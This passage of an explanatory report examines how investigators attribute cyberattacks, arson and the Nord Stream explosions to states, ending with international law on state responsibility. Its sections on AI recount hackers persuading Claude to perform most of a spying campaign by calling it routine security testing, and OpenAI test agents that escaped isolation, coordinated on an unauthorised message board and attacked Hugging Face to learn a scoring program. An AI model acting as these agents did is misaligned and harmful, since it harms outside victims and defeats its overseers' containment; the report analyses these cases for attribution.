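The Justice Department made a fuller public case in September 2018, nearly four years after the attack, when it released a complaint of almost 180 pages against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The FBI had connected email and social media accounts that the attackers used to accounts Park had used at work. It described his employer, Chosun Expo, which had an office in Dalian, China, as a front for the North Korean government. The complaint let outsiders follow the argument linking the malware to Park and, through his employer,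 to the North Korean government.

### Two Russian services and one Polish attack

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and severe cold, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, compared the attacks to arson. Security software stopped the attackers from destroying data at the heat and power plant, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*.

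Polish officials blamed Russia for a cyberattack on Poland's energy grid before they had explained how it worked or how they knew its purpose, as Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper* pointed out. The attackers used a wiper, a program that destroys data, which supported the officials' view that the attack was meant to do damage.

The investigators agreed that Russia was responsible but disagreed about which Russian service carried out the attack. In January 2026, the Slovak security company ESET attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm, which is part of the GRU, because the wiper and the attackers' methods overlapped strongly with earlier Sandworm attacks (ESET, 2026). Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems, also leaned towards Sandworm. CERT Polska attributed the attack to Static Tundra, which analysts link to Center 16 of the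 Federal Security Service (FSB), because the hacked servers and routers that the attackers worked through, and the patterns of their traffic, closely matched Static Tundra's. CERT Polska considered the wiper's resemblance to Sandworm's too general to be strong evidence.

ESET knew the malware well because its software had blocked the wiper at one energy company, whereas CERT Polska could follow the attackers across many sites.

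Past behaviour alone would make Sandworm a likelier suspect than Static Tundra. *Russian Sandworm group attacks energy company in Poland with DynoWiper* reports that ESET investigated more than ten destructive incidents in 2025 that it attributed to Sandworm, almost all of them in Ukraine. According to ESET, Sandworm had also attacked Polish logistics companies in October 2022 and disguised the destruction as ransomware. Static Tundra had a long record of spying on energy companies, but nobody had publicly blamed it for destroying anything before.

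CERT Polska's case is still somewhat stronger, because two groups rarely end up on the same hacked routers by chance, while wipers tend to look alike because they all do much the same job. One service may also have supplied the access and the other the wiper. Unless both took part, at least one investigator has blamed the wrong cluster, so their agreement on Russia is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

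The public argument about the culprit also concerned only part of the attack until August, when CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers had hit a second heat and power plant in the same month as the first. CERT Polska had needed more than three months to establish that they got in through a private mobile data network.

### Iranian hackers and a Chinese model

The Polish investigators also suspected that a language model had written part of the wiper used against the manufacturer. Code from a language model contains few of the attacker's own coding habits, so it is less useful for identifying them.

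France, though, used familiar kinds of evidence when it blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the attack on supermarket refrigerators in October 2026. According to The Straits Times, French investigators tied the attack to the digital infrastructure of Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of the Guards, matched its pattern to the unit's earlier intrusions, and found traces of Farsi. The Paris prosecutor also cited internet addresses of devices in Iran, according to Outlook India's *France-Iran Cyberattack*.

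The Farsi is the weakest evidence because it is easy to plant. The Iranian addresses are slightly stronger, though a forger could have hacked a computer in Iran. The infrastructure and the earlier intrusions are much harder to explain as forgery. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) reports that in April Shahid Kaveh searched on a massive scale for industrial systems made by Schneider Electric, including in France. The same attackers later disrupted Schneider equipment at several small French hydroelectric plants, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). To frame Iran, a forger would have had to start six months in advance or take over the unit's servers, as Turla once did with those of other Iranian hackers.

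There was also a hint before the attack. In early October a group calling itself Cyber Isnaad Front released a video about its sabotage of an Israeli food plant, with a taunt in French about protests in France, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). The French regard the group as another of Shahid Kaveh's false names. To link the unit to the state, the French named its two leaders and the head of the Guards' cyber command above them. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* adds that leaked Iranian documents from 2020 showed the unit studying how to damage shipping and petrol stations, with France among the possible targets. The documents are evidence of the unit's interest but do not show that anyone carried out the plans.

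France is probably right about October. But its report is only five pages long, and Reuters could not establish exactly how France reached its conclusion. The report does not cover the November attacks. In late November, The Irish Times wrote that nobody had yet blamed any group for the attacks in ten other European countries.

On 12 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, agreed with France that Iranians were behind the French attack and added that they had used a Chinese AI model. "That was a Chinese model," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*, and his next words were about "the Iranians using a Chinese model". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objected that he had offered no public technical evidence. The objection is fair, but the article left out his reference to the Iranians, and without it he could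 seem to be blaming China for the attack.

UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran* reports that French investigators found the attackers had used a Chinese-made scanning tool to search the internet for refrigeration units. It mentions no AI model. Bessent may have had intelligence he could not share, or he may have confused the scanner with a model. He also put the number of shops at 150 when France had counted about 700 sites, so he was not being careful with the details. If the attack was as easy as experts told Reuters it looked, the hackers would hardly have needed AI.

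Even if Bessent was right, people all over the world use Chinese models, so the model's origin would say very little about the attackers.

### Artex and the breach at the CIA

Investigators faced the same difficulty in a case where AI probably did play a part. On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into a system that the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. According to Mint, the hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released in July to help organisations test their defences. Investigators had not established who was responsible, but Outlook India reports that two people familiar with the matter said early signs, including the use of Artex, had raised suspicions of China.

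By November, an attacker's use of Artex was poor evidence of a link to China, even though the tool's author was Chinese. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* says that the tool's developer stopped publishing it in October, after the security company CrowdStrike reported malicious use, but that copies, translations and renamed versions were still circulating. Criminals had used it to break into the European Commission. The FBI warned on 13 November that people with little technical skill could use Artex to attack several organisations at once, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. Attackers had already used it against South Korean financial institutions and stolen the personal information of about 67,000 people.

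The tool would still help link the intrusion to China if Chinese intelligence used it far more than everyone else did, but nobody has published evidence of that. The other early signs may be stronger evidence, but the officials have not said what they are. TechRadar describes the intruders as "what appear to be Chinese hackers", which goes further than the reporting it relies on.

Attackers' use of common tools made attribution difficult even before AI. In its review of 2025, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2026) described attackers sharing tools and methods, and a fading distinction between criminals and states. AI adds to the problem because a beginner with a good tool can now carry out an attack that once took a skilled team. Analysts have often treated a high level of skill as a sign of a state, but it is now a less reliable one.

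### What the AI provider can see

An attacker who uses a commercial AI model leaves records with the company that runs it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool Claude Code and investigated for ten days, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic concluded that a group it called GTG-1002 had tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded at a small number. The hackers had told Claude it was taking part in routine security testing, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. They were spying, and Anthropic reported no sabotage.

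Investigators who start from a victim's network have to infer what the intruders wanted from what they accessed. Anthropic could read the instructions the hackers typed and see what the model did in response, across all 30 targets. Such records are excellent evidence of what an account's users intended and how they worked, including at targets where the break-in failed and the victim noticed nothing.

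They are weaker evidence of who the users worked for. Hackers seldom name their employer, and they can open accounts under false identities and write in a foreign language. Anthropic said "with high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. Fox Business's *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* notes that no independent agency had confirmed this and quotes the Chinese embassy calling it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers as Chinese-backed. Anthropic's public report did not explain this and listed no addresses or files that other investigators could compare with their own.

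The account of the operation is well supported, because Anthropic held the records and had little reason to invent an embarrassing misuse of its own product. The attribution to China may also be right, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word for it.

Hackers who download a model and run it on their own computers leave no records with the company that built it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), all connected with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that AI could make confident attribution impossible by producing attacks that are very hard to trace and disinformation that hides who was responsible. They do not test this against actual attacks. In the GTG-1002 case, the use of AI gave investigators more evidence than they would have had without it. The next group may have learned from that and chosen a model it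 can run itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, hundreds of coordinated intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Much of the AI industry depends on the company, and an outsider could easily have taken such a large, coordinated attack on it for the work of a state.

According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own AI agents were probably responsible for the attack. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by themselves. They had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

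METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

As with GTG-1002, the AI developer held the best evidence. Hugging Face could study what the intruders had done on its own systems, but the agents' messages to one another showed how they had organised themselves and what they were after. The attribution is also unusually secure, because OpenAI accused itself despite some harm to its reputation, and outside investigators examined the case.

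The intrusion was a hostile act against an AI company, but no government was involved, and it was not sabotage, since nobody seems to have meant to weaken Hugging Face. If OpenAI had missed its agents' part in the attack or kept quiet about it, investigators could have spent months trying to decide which country's hackers were responsible. In future attacks on AI companies, investigators will have to consider another developer's agents as well as states and criminals, and they will probably need that developer's records to rule the agents out.

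## How is a fire or an explosion traced to a state?

Unlike a hacker, who can attack a company from another continent, an arsonist has to go to the building. On the way he may pass a camera, drop something or use his phone, so the police often catch him within days. It takes them longer to find out who paid him, and longer still to show that whoever paid him was working for a government.

### From the scene to the sponsor

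Fire investigators work out where the fire began and test the debris there for fuel. If they find petrol in a place where nobody kept any, the fire was probably deliberate. After an explosion, chemists can often identify the explosive from its residue, and fragments may show what set it off. This evidence rarely leads to a state by itself, because petrol and matches are widely sold and criminals can get military explosives too.

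The police then look for whoever was there, using camera footage, witnesses, fingerprints, DNA and records of which phones were nearby. Once they have a suspect, his phone may show who hired him, and his bank account or cryptocurrency wallet may show who paid him. The trail often ends at an online account under an invented name, and an intelligence service may be needed to find out who was using it.

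British investigators traced most of this chain after a fire in March 2024 at a London warehouse holding Starlink satellite equipment for Ukraine. UNN's *Poland accused Russia of setting fire to a Starlink station* reports that a court found three men guilty of the arson in 2025 and that prosecutors said Russian intelligence had planned it. The organiser, Dylan Earl, had already pleaded guilty. He had discussed the job on Telegram with an account that prosecutors linked to Wagner, the Russian mercenary company, so the court could read what the recruiter had asked him to do.

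### Hired strangers

Intelligence officers used to meet their agents in person, which gave the other side a chance to see them together. European governments have expelled hundreds of suspected Russian intelligence officers since 2022, and Russia now often hires strangers online for single jobs.

Recruiters usually make contact through social media, according to Romania's domestic intelligence service, the SRI. They first offer money for a task that seems harmless, such as photographing a building, and later ask for arson or murder, as Marica reports in *Romanian intelligence links fire at Carfil industrial platform to Russian-coordinated sabotage network*. They may blackmail a recruit who refuses.

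Suppose an intelligence officer asks a criminal abroad to arrange a fire. The criminal finds a volunteer on Telegram, and the volunteer brings a friend. If the police arrest the friend, he can name only the volunteer, who can name only a Telegram account. The criminal knows more, but he may live in a country that will not extradite him. Some of the people caught say they did not know Moscow had hired them. That may well be true, but they also have a reason to say it, because working for a foreign state can mean a longer sentence.

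Polish investigators pieced together one such chain, starting with a recruit who was caught before he did anything. The man, a Ukrainian, admitted planning to burn down a paint factory in Wrocław and received three years in prison. Radio Svoboda's *У Польщі трьох поляків і трьох білорусів звинуватили в диверсіях* reports that he was the seventeenth person detained after being recruited through Telegram. ČT24's *Polské úřady obvinily šest lidí ze žhářských útoků spáchaných na zakázku Moskvy* reports that evidence from his case led investigators to suspect an organised gang of recruiting people and setting fires for a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors later charged three Poles and three Belarusians over fires or attempted fires at a restaurant in Gdynia, a warehouse in Gdańsk and a pallet store near Warsaw.

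They treated the warehouse and the pallet store as sabotage for a foreign service, but not the restaurant. So the same gang seems to have acted both for a state and for ordinary criminal reasons. Investigators who link a new fire to people who once worked for Russia still have to find out who wanted it set.

The recruiter cannot trust a stranger to do the work. In 2024 Romania's intelligence service (SRI) caught a Colombian, Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa, whom it accuses of preparing sabotage near Bucharest for Russia. His handlers had booked and paid for his travel, and told him to send pictures with recognisable landmarks to confirm that he was following instructions, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Intelligence Service prevented Russia-backed sabotage attempt* (2025). If the police seize the phone, such pictures also give them a dated record of the job.

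### The Carfil fire

On 14 September 2026 a fire on an industrial estate in Brașov, Romania, destroyed two car workshops, a vehicle inspection station, a solar panel firm and a car wash. The businesses rented space beside Carfil, a state-owned arms maker. Știrile ProTV's *La cât se ridică paguba cauzată de sabotajul Rusiei* puts their losses at more than half a million euros and reports that investigators found two rags, matches, a hammer and the cap of a canister. The estate's director thought the arsonist had studied the place, because the man avoided every camera except one on the roof, which he presumably missed. Another recording shows him leaving with a second man and a bicycle.

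This leaves little doubt that the fire was deliberate, but it doesn't link the fire to Russia. An owner who wanted the insurance money or a competitor with a grudge could have hired the same two men.

The SRI announced on 26 October that a network coordinated from Russia was involved. The prosecutors for organised crime and terrorism (DIICOT) said that two Belarusian suspects were already in custody in Germany, where they had allegedly been preparing similar attacks. A third suspect, a Ukrainian, was in Poland. ProTV reports that he had directed the other two and that the Poles had captured him. DIICOT said only that he had been located, and Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage network behind Romanian arson attack, officials say* described him as still at large. The suspects are charged with attempted sabotage, perhaps because the fire missed the arms factory.

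The Romanian authorities published a video, the suspects' nationalities and the countries where the suspects were found, but not their evidence of a connection with Russia. According to press reports, they named no Russian service or officer and cited no message or payment. Prompt Media's *Trei cetățeni din Belarus și Ucraina, cercetați pentru tentativă* (2026) reports that the SRI said coordinators in Russia had given the network a long list of military and industrial targets across the region, but that the authorities have not made the locations public. They may have good reason, because publishing the list would reveal to Russia what Romania knows and frighten people who work at those sites.

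Some reports claimed more than the officials had. Digi24's *Rețea coordonată din Rusia, care voia sabotarea fabricii Carfil din Brașov, identificată* (2026) began by saying that Russia's secret services had directly coordinated the network, though in the statement it quotes, the SRI said only that the coordinators were in Russia. The Kyiv Independent wrote that Russian operatives had coerced the three suspects, but the SRI had mentioned blackmail only as something that recruiters in general resort to.

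The SRI also said that members of these networks hide by booking travel and lodging in other people's names, using foreign SIM cards and sending encrypted messages. Drug dealers do all of these things too, and the SRI added that the signs are meaningful only together and in context.

The Romanian account is probably right. Carfil's managing director told ProTV that the company had been warned in February or March that saboteurs were interested in it, so somebody had relevant intelligence months before the fire. The German arrests also support the account, because they suggest that the two Belarusians were not just settling a quarrel in Brașov. But both points come from officials or people they had briefed, and the evidence will not be properly tested unless Romania gets custody of the suspects and tries them.

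### Two Estonian robot and drone makers

Milrem Robotics builds unmanned ground vehicles in Tallinn, and Ukraine uses them to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. On the night of 14 August a local resident noticed something suspicious near one of the company's buildings and called the emergency services, who quickly put out a fire. Latvian police detained three suspects, all Latvian citizens, two on 17 August and one the next day. The police also seized data storage devices and items the suspects may have used to start the fire, according to ERR News' *Estonia summons Russian chargé d'affaires over defense firm sabotage* (2026).

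A month later, when the suspects arrived from Latvia in mid-September, an Estonian prosecutor described the case as damage to property and said that every explanation remained open, including sabotage, according to Moise's *Estonia acuză Rusia pentru incendiul de la Milrem Robotics* (2026). On 29 September the government said "with full confidence" that Russia's special services had commissioned the attack, as Defense News reported in *Estonia blames Russia in arson attack on military robotics firm Milrem* (2026). The Kremlin called the accusation baseless.

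Estonia's Internal Security Service gave only one reason in public, that the method was "consistent with other acts of sabotage carried out in Europe on behalf of Russia" (quoted in Associated Press, *Estonia blames Russia for arson attack on defense company*, 2026). This is weak evidence on its own, because a competitor who hired three Latvians to burn the building would have produced much the same scene. The comparison also assumes that the earlier attributions were correct, so a mistake in one case could spread to the next. The investigators had six weeks to examine the seized devices, and their confidence may well come from what they found there, but they have not shown it to anyone outside the investigation.

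At 3.06 a.m. on 14 November, attackers tried to break into and set fire to the premises of Threod Systems, which makes reconnaissance and attack drones near Tallinn. The company's guards stopped them. Estonia's Internal Security Service blamed Russia's GRU a day later, according to ERR News' *8 detained after GRU-linked arson at Estonian drone company Threod Systems*. The police had already detained eight people, all residents of Latvia.

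The head of the service said that counterintelligence had "confirmed" Russian involvement. Estonia's prosecutor general, Astrid Asi, who unlike him has to prove the case in court, was more careful at the same press conference. UNN's *An attempt was made to set fire to the building* reports that she called the attack a contract crime and said the information collected so far supported the theory that Russian services were behind it.

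Investigators cannot have searched much of eight people's phones in a day and a half, so the accusation probably rests on something else, such as an informer, an intercepted message or what the Milrem suspects had already told them. Estonia has experience with such cases. It and its partners have identified and detained more than 20 people for physical attacks on Russia's behalf since 2022, according to Defence24's *Russia ordered arson attack on Milrem Robotics. Estonia points directly to Moscow* (2026). The government was confident enough to announce that it would close every road crossing to Russia from 1 December.

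### The Starlink fires

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connects its satellites to the rest of the internet through ground stations. One of these stations, about 40 kilometres south of Warsaw, also serves Ukraine. Late on 23 September 2026, a fire broke out around its power equipment. The fire caused no major disruption, according to The Insider's *Germany detains two suspects in arson attack on Starlink station near Warsaw*.

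UA.News' *Poland suspects Russian intelligence of setting fire to a Starlink station* (2026) reports that the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, first said only that the fire "doesn't look good" and that he would wait for complete confirmation before calling it sabotage. On 12 October, after Germany arrested two Turkish citizens, the minister in charge of Poland's intelligence services said he had "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was responsible.

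German police later arrested a third Turkish citizen, whom they suspect of directing the other two, and seized eight mobile phones. Der Spiegel reported that investigators suspect a Turkish gang, the Daltons, of acting on orders from Moscow. According to The Insider's *German police arrest Turkish man suspected of organizing arson attack*, Russia detained the gang's suspected leader in 2024, and German intelligence officials say it then released him and took him under its protection. If so, Russia had leverage over him and an easy way to reach him. Moscow could have given the order this way, but this does not establish that it did. Turkish police have also made 85 arrests over the attack, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*.

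In October attackers set fire to Starlink equipment in Bulgaria and tried to do the same in Lithuania. Lithuanian police said later that month that the same two men had carried out both attacks and were connected with the people behind the Polish fire. Connecting arson attacks in this way is like grouping hacks into an activity cluster. Once police have linked the culprits, attacks in three countries are much harder to explain as local quarrels. Investigators can also pool any messages and payment records they recover, since a recruiter who was careful in one country may have made a mistake in another.

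The four best-documented cases compare as follows.

| Attack in 2026 | Days until a government accused Russia | Whom it blamed | Suspects at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milrem Robotics, Estonia, 15 August | 45 | Russia's special services | Three Latvians |
| Carfil industrial estate, Romania, 14 September | 42 | Coordinators in Russia | Two Belarusians and a Ukrainian |
| Starlink station, Poland, 23 September | 19 | Russian intelligence services | Two Turks |
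| Threod Systems, Estonia, 14 November | 1 | The GRU | Eight residents of Latvia |

None of the suspects was Russian. In each case the police fairly quickly found the people they believe responsible, and the government then named a sponsor but did not release the evidence connecting the suspects to that sponsor.

### What the lists of incidents count

The Associated Press has recorded more than 210 incidents in Europe since February 2022 that Western officials have linked to Russia. Its list covers cyberattacks, spying and attempts to kill people as well as fires. In September the agency still put the figure at around 200.

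Researchers who count more narrowly get much smaller numbers. CSIS counted three Russian attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Bart Schuurman of Leiden University counted six, 13 and 44 for the same years. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, counted both suspected and confirmed sabotage and found that attacks nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024.

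The lists agree that attacks rose steeply up to 2024, but they are not independent, because they draw largely on the same press reports and official statements. Some of the increase may also come from officials and reporters looking harder for sabotage. A warehouse fire that would have raised no suspicion in 2021 now prompts a call to the security service. On the other hand, the lists omit any arson that everyone mistakes for an electrical fault.

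None of these totals is limited to cases proved in court. An official's accusation is enough to put an incident on the Associated Press list. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share that courts have confirmed, and it would be hard to calculate because many cases are still under investigation and others never produced a suspect. Even a conviction may not establish that a state was responsible, because a court can send a man to prison for arson without deciding who paid him.

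The totals therefore support the claim that Russia is running a campaign, since it is unlikely that so many governments, investigating separately, are all mistaken. They are much weaker evidence of Russian involvement in any single fire. *Sabotaje și operațiuni de destabilizare în Europa* (Buș, 2026) describes a list by the Moldovan project DISINFO.MD that mixes incidents governments have attributed to Russia with others they are still investigating for a possible link.

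### Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022, explosions on the Baltic seabed wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which Russia had built to carry gas to Germany. Many in the West suspected Russia, although governments did not accuse it. Russia had recently cut off the gas, it had the necessary divers and submarines, and its navy had reportedly been moving about in the area (DCNews, *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*). President Putin blamed the "Anglo-Saxons", meaning the Americans and the British.

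Denmark and Sweden closed their inquiries without publicly naming a culprit. German investigators examined a sailing yacht, the *Andromeda*, and found traces of explosive on board. They also established that someone had chartered it with forged documents. These findings led them to a group of Ukrainians. Italian police arrested one of them, the former officer Serhii Kuznetsov, in August 2025, and his trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026.

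Prosecutors say that Kuznetsov led six others (a skipper, an explosives expert and four deep-sea divers) and that the group attached four charges with timers to the pipelines. finanzen.ch's *Nord Stream AG vom Strafprozess um Anschlag ausgeschlossen* (2026) reports the allegation that Ukrainian state bodies knew of the attack and approved it. DCNews quotes the indictment as saying that the group acted on their orders. The German case has to establish whether officials ordered the attack or only approved it. Kuznetsov and the Ukrainian government deny any involvement. Press reports have alleged that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then head of the army, oversaw the operation without President Zelensky's knowledge, according to Anews' *German court orders Nord Stream sabotage trial of former Ukrainian officer* (2026). Zaluzhnyi has denied it.

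Much of the evidence heard so far concerns the yacht. A harbourmaster on the German island of Rügen remembered five men and a woman who paid in cash and bought an unusual amount of fuel, according to dpa-AFX's *Nord-Stream-Prozess* (2026). There are seven people in the indictment, so he may have miscounted, or one of them may have been elsewhere. Another sailor met the crew in a Swedish harbour and asked about a tracking signal that was setting off his alarm. He recalled that this simple question confused them, which would not have happened with ordinary amateurs.

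In early December a federal police officer testified about a smartphone that Italian authorities seized when they arrested Kuznetsov. The phone and its online storage held sea charts of the Baltic, pictures of underwater drones and the routes of Russian pipelines. The officer could not say whether the phone was Kuznetsov's own, a spare or one the family shared, Vedomosti reported, citing a Hamburg newspaper. One of the accounts was in Kuznetsov's mother's name. The defence says four years of investigation have produced only circumstantial evidence.

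Germany's trial of a Ukrainian over the Nord Stream sabotage had not reached a verdict by early December 2026, and the court expected hearings to continue until February. A second suspect was in Croatia, waiting for a decision on his extradition. A Polish court had refused to send him to Germany the year before, according to Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026).

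The case against the yacht's crew looks fairly strong, the case against Kuznetsov himself looks weaker, and the Ukrainian state's role is the least certain. If the prosecutors are right, anyone who concluded in 2022 that Russia must have done it was wrong. They relied on motive, means and past conduct, which are also the main reasons people now suspect Russia whenever an arms factory catches fire. Those reasons are stronger for a factory that supplies Ukraine than they were for a pipeline that Russia owned, but they justify only an investigation.

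### Arsonists with no state behind them

People may also attack the technology industry because they hate it. In September 2025 somebody set fire to power lines in south-east Berlin and cut off electricity to about 50,000 customers. An anonymous letter said the target was a technology park and its arms, robotics and AI firms. On 3 January 2026, in freezing weather, another fire cut off power to about 45,000 households and 2,000 businesses in the south-west of the city, some of which went without it for four days. In a letter signed by the "Volcano Group", the writers complained about the energy that AI consumes, among other things.

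Some commentators thought the January letter read like a translation from Russian and suspected a false flag. Odd language is poor evidence of that, as with the traces of Farsi in the French refrigerator case, and activists can also write awkwardly. Arsonists in and around Berlin had signed letters with versions of the Volcano name since 2011, including after an attack on a Tesla factory's power supply in 2024. The police considered the letter genuine, and German officials treated the fire as the work of left-wing extremists. They are most likely right, although the group has no membership list and others could use its name.

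Hostility to AI extends beyond Berlin and the left. The Soufan Center, a New York research group that studies extremism, surveyed online comments about data centres for its brief *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) and found that threats to sabotage the centres had multiplied over the previous year. The people making the threats had religious, environmental and economic motives, and many wanted to destroy the data centres to protect their livelihoods. The brief gives no count of the threats, and most people who post such things never act on them. In the one real fire it mentions, protesters in Nepal burned a data centre in Kathmandu in 2025 and disrupted the internet across the country, but they were angry about corruption and unemployment, and it was not an AI data centre.

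If an American or German data centre burns in peacetime, there will be plenty of domestic suspects. Investigators will learn little from the method, since hired recruits and committed activists both use petrol. Money is better evidence. A recruit expects payment and has to prove to someone that he did the job, whereas an activist usually pays his own expenses and has a history of stating his beliefs. The two categories can overlap, because a foreign recruiter could offer an angry activist money, or just encouragement, without saying where he is from.

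### Testing a claim of responsibility

Extremists generally want people to know why they attacked, so a letter claiming the attack may be the first real lead. The police compare it with details they have kept from the press, such as exactly where the fire began or what the attackers left behind. They also check whether the letter appeared before news of the attack, and whether the same people have used the same channel before. If the author knew things only the attacker could know, he was probably involved or in touch with someone who was. He may still be lying about his reasons or about whom he worked for.

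False claims can also help investigators. On 1 August 2024 a short circuit caused a fire in Bragadiru, in southern Romania. Russian Telegram channels announced that a Ukrainian resistance group had burned down a depot that stored fuel for Ukraine, but they gave the location as a different Bragadiru, the town near Bucharest where the Colombian recruit had been photographing a recycling depot. The recruit had already been in custody for two days, and the Romanians believe that his handlers heard about the fire and assumed he had done his job.

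## What proof is needed to hold a state responsible, and who decides?

Estonia took a day to blame Russia's GRU for the attempted fire at Threod Systems and published none of its evidence. A government can accuse another in this way without anyone's permission. To hold a state legally responsible, the accuser has to show that the act counts as the state's own and that it broke one of the state's obligations under international law. Burning down a factory in another country in peacetime plainly breaks such an obligation, so the dispute is mostly about whether the act was the state's.

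### When an act is the state's own

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) collect the rules on state responsibility. The commission is a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Courts and governments widely treat its articles as a fair account of existing law, although the articles are not a treaty.

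A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, which include its army, ministries, intelligence services and provincial governments. If a Chinese provincial government ordered the campaign against American data centres that OpenAI reported, the campaign was China's act even if the central government knew nothing about it.

A state is also responsible for the acts of private bodies that exercise public powers under its law, such as a company that runs prisons. Sabotage by a state-owned company is not automatically the state's act.

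A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official role, even if they disobey orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their rank and the means that came with it. So if investigators can prove that an intelligence officer ordered an arson attack in his official role, they do not have to prove that his superiors knew.

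Under Article 8, a private person's act counts as the state's only if the person was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it has to concern the act in question, not just the person's general relationship with the state. The commission cites Black Tom as an example.

A state can also become responsible for an act afterwards by adopting it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, no one could prove that they were acting for Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on Washington, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. A state does not become responsible merely by praising an act, for example when a minister calls an arsonist a hero.

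### Effective control and overall control

In the 1980s the United States armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that the contras' atrocities were not American acts. Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the atrocities took place. Heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended on American help, did not prove that the United States had directed the crimes.

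In the same judgment, the court did hold the United States responsible for mines in Nicaraguan harbours. Latin Americans paid and instructed by the CIA had laid them under American supervision. So the court was willing to hold a state responsible for the acts of hired saboteurs once it knew who had given them the job.

In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia criticised the ICJ's test as too strict and used a looser one. It was trying Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, and had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. The judges required only "overall control", meaning that the state helps plan and supervise a force's operations in addition to paying and equipping it. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal faced a different question, since it tried individuals and had no power to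 rule on a state's responsibility.

The ICJ kept its own test in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's suit against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. The judges accepted that Serbia had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support but did not find that it had effective control of the forces behind the massacre, according to IWPR's *Genocide Acquittal Provokes Legal Debate*. The court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide but not for committing it, as Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) explain in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*.

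The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, disagreed. In a dissent published by the International Court of Justice (2007), he argued that overall control was the better test when a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. His concern is valid, because the strict test favors a state that pays a violent group and deliberately avoids asking what it is doing. But overall control can make a state answer for crimes it neither ordered nor wanted. For now, a government that sues another over sabotage has to expect the strict test to apply.

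Suppose a man burns down a chip plant. The police establish that a criminal gang paid him, and that a rival state's intelligence service pays the gang. Whether the state is responsible depends on what else the police can prove.

| What else the investigators can prove | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| An officer told the gang to have the plant burned | Responsible, because of the instruction | Responsible, because of the instruction |
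| The service gave no explicit order but ran the operation, including its timing | Responsible | Responsible |
| The service helps to plan the gang's campaign, but the gang chose this plant itself | Not responsible | Responsible, if the gang is organised like an armed force |
| The service only sends money | Not responsible | Not responsible |

The tests disagree only in the third row, and only for some gangs. In Tadić the judges limited the overall control test to groups organised like a military. For a single person or a loose group, they too required specific instructions or the state's public approval afterwards. A few strangers recruited on Telegram are unlikely to qualify as a military-style group, so the dispute between the two courts matters less for hired arsonists than for a movement such as Hezbollah.

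An arsonist may also go further than anyone asked. If the officer wanted photographs of the plant and the man decided to burn it, the fire is probably his own act. If the officer ordered a fire in the car park and it spread to the plant, the state is responsible for the damage to the plant too, because it resulted from the fire the officer ordered.

### What the International Court of Justice accepts as proof

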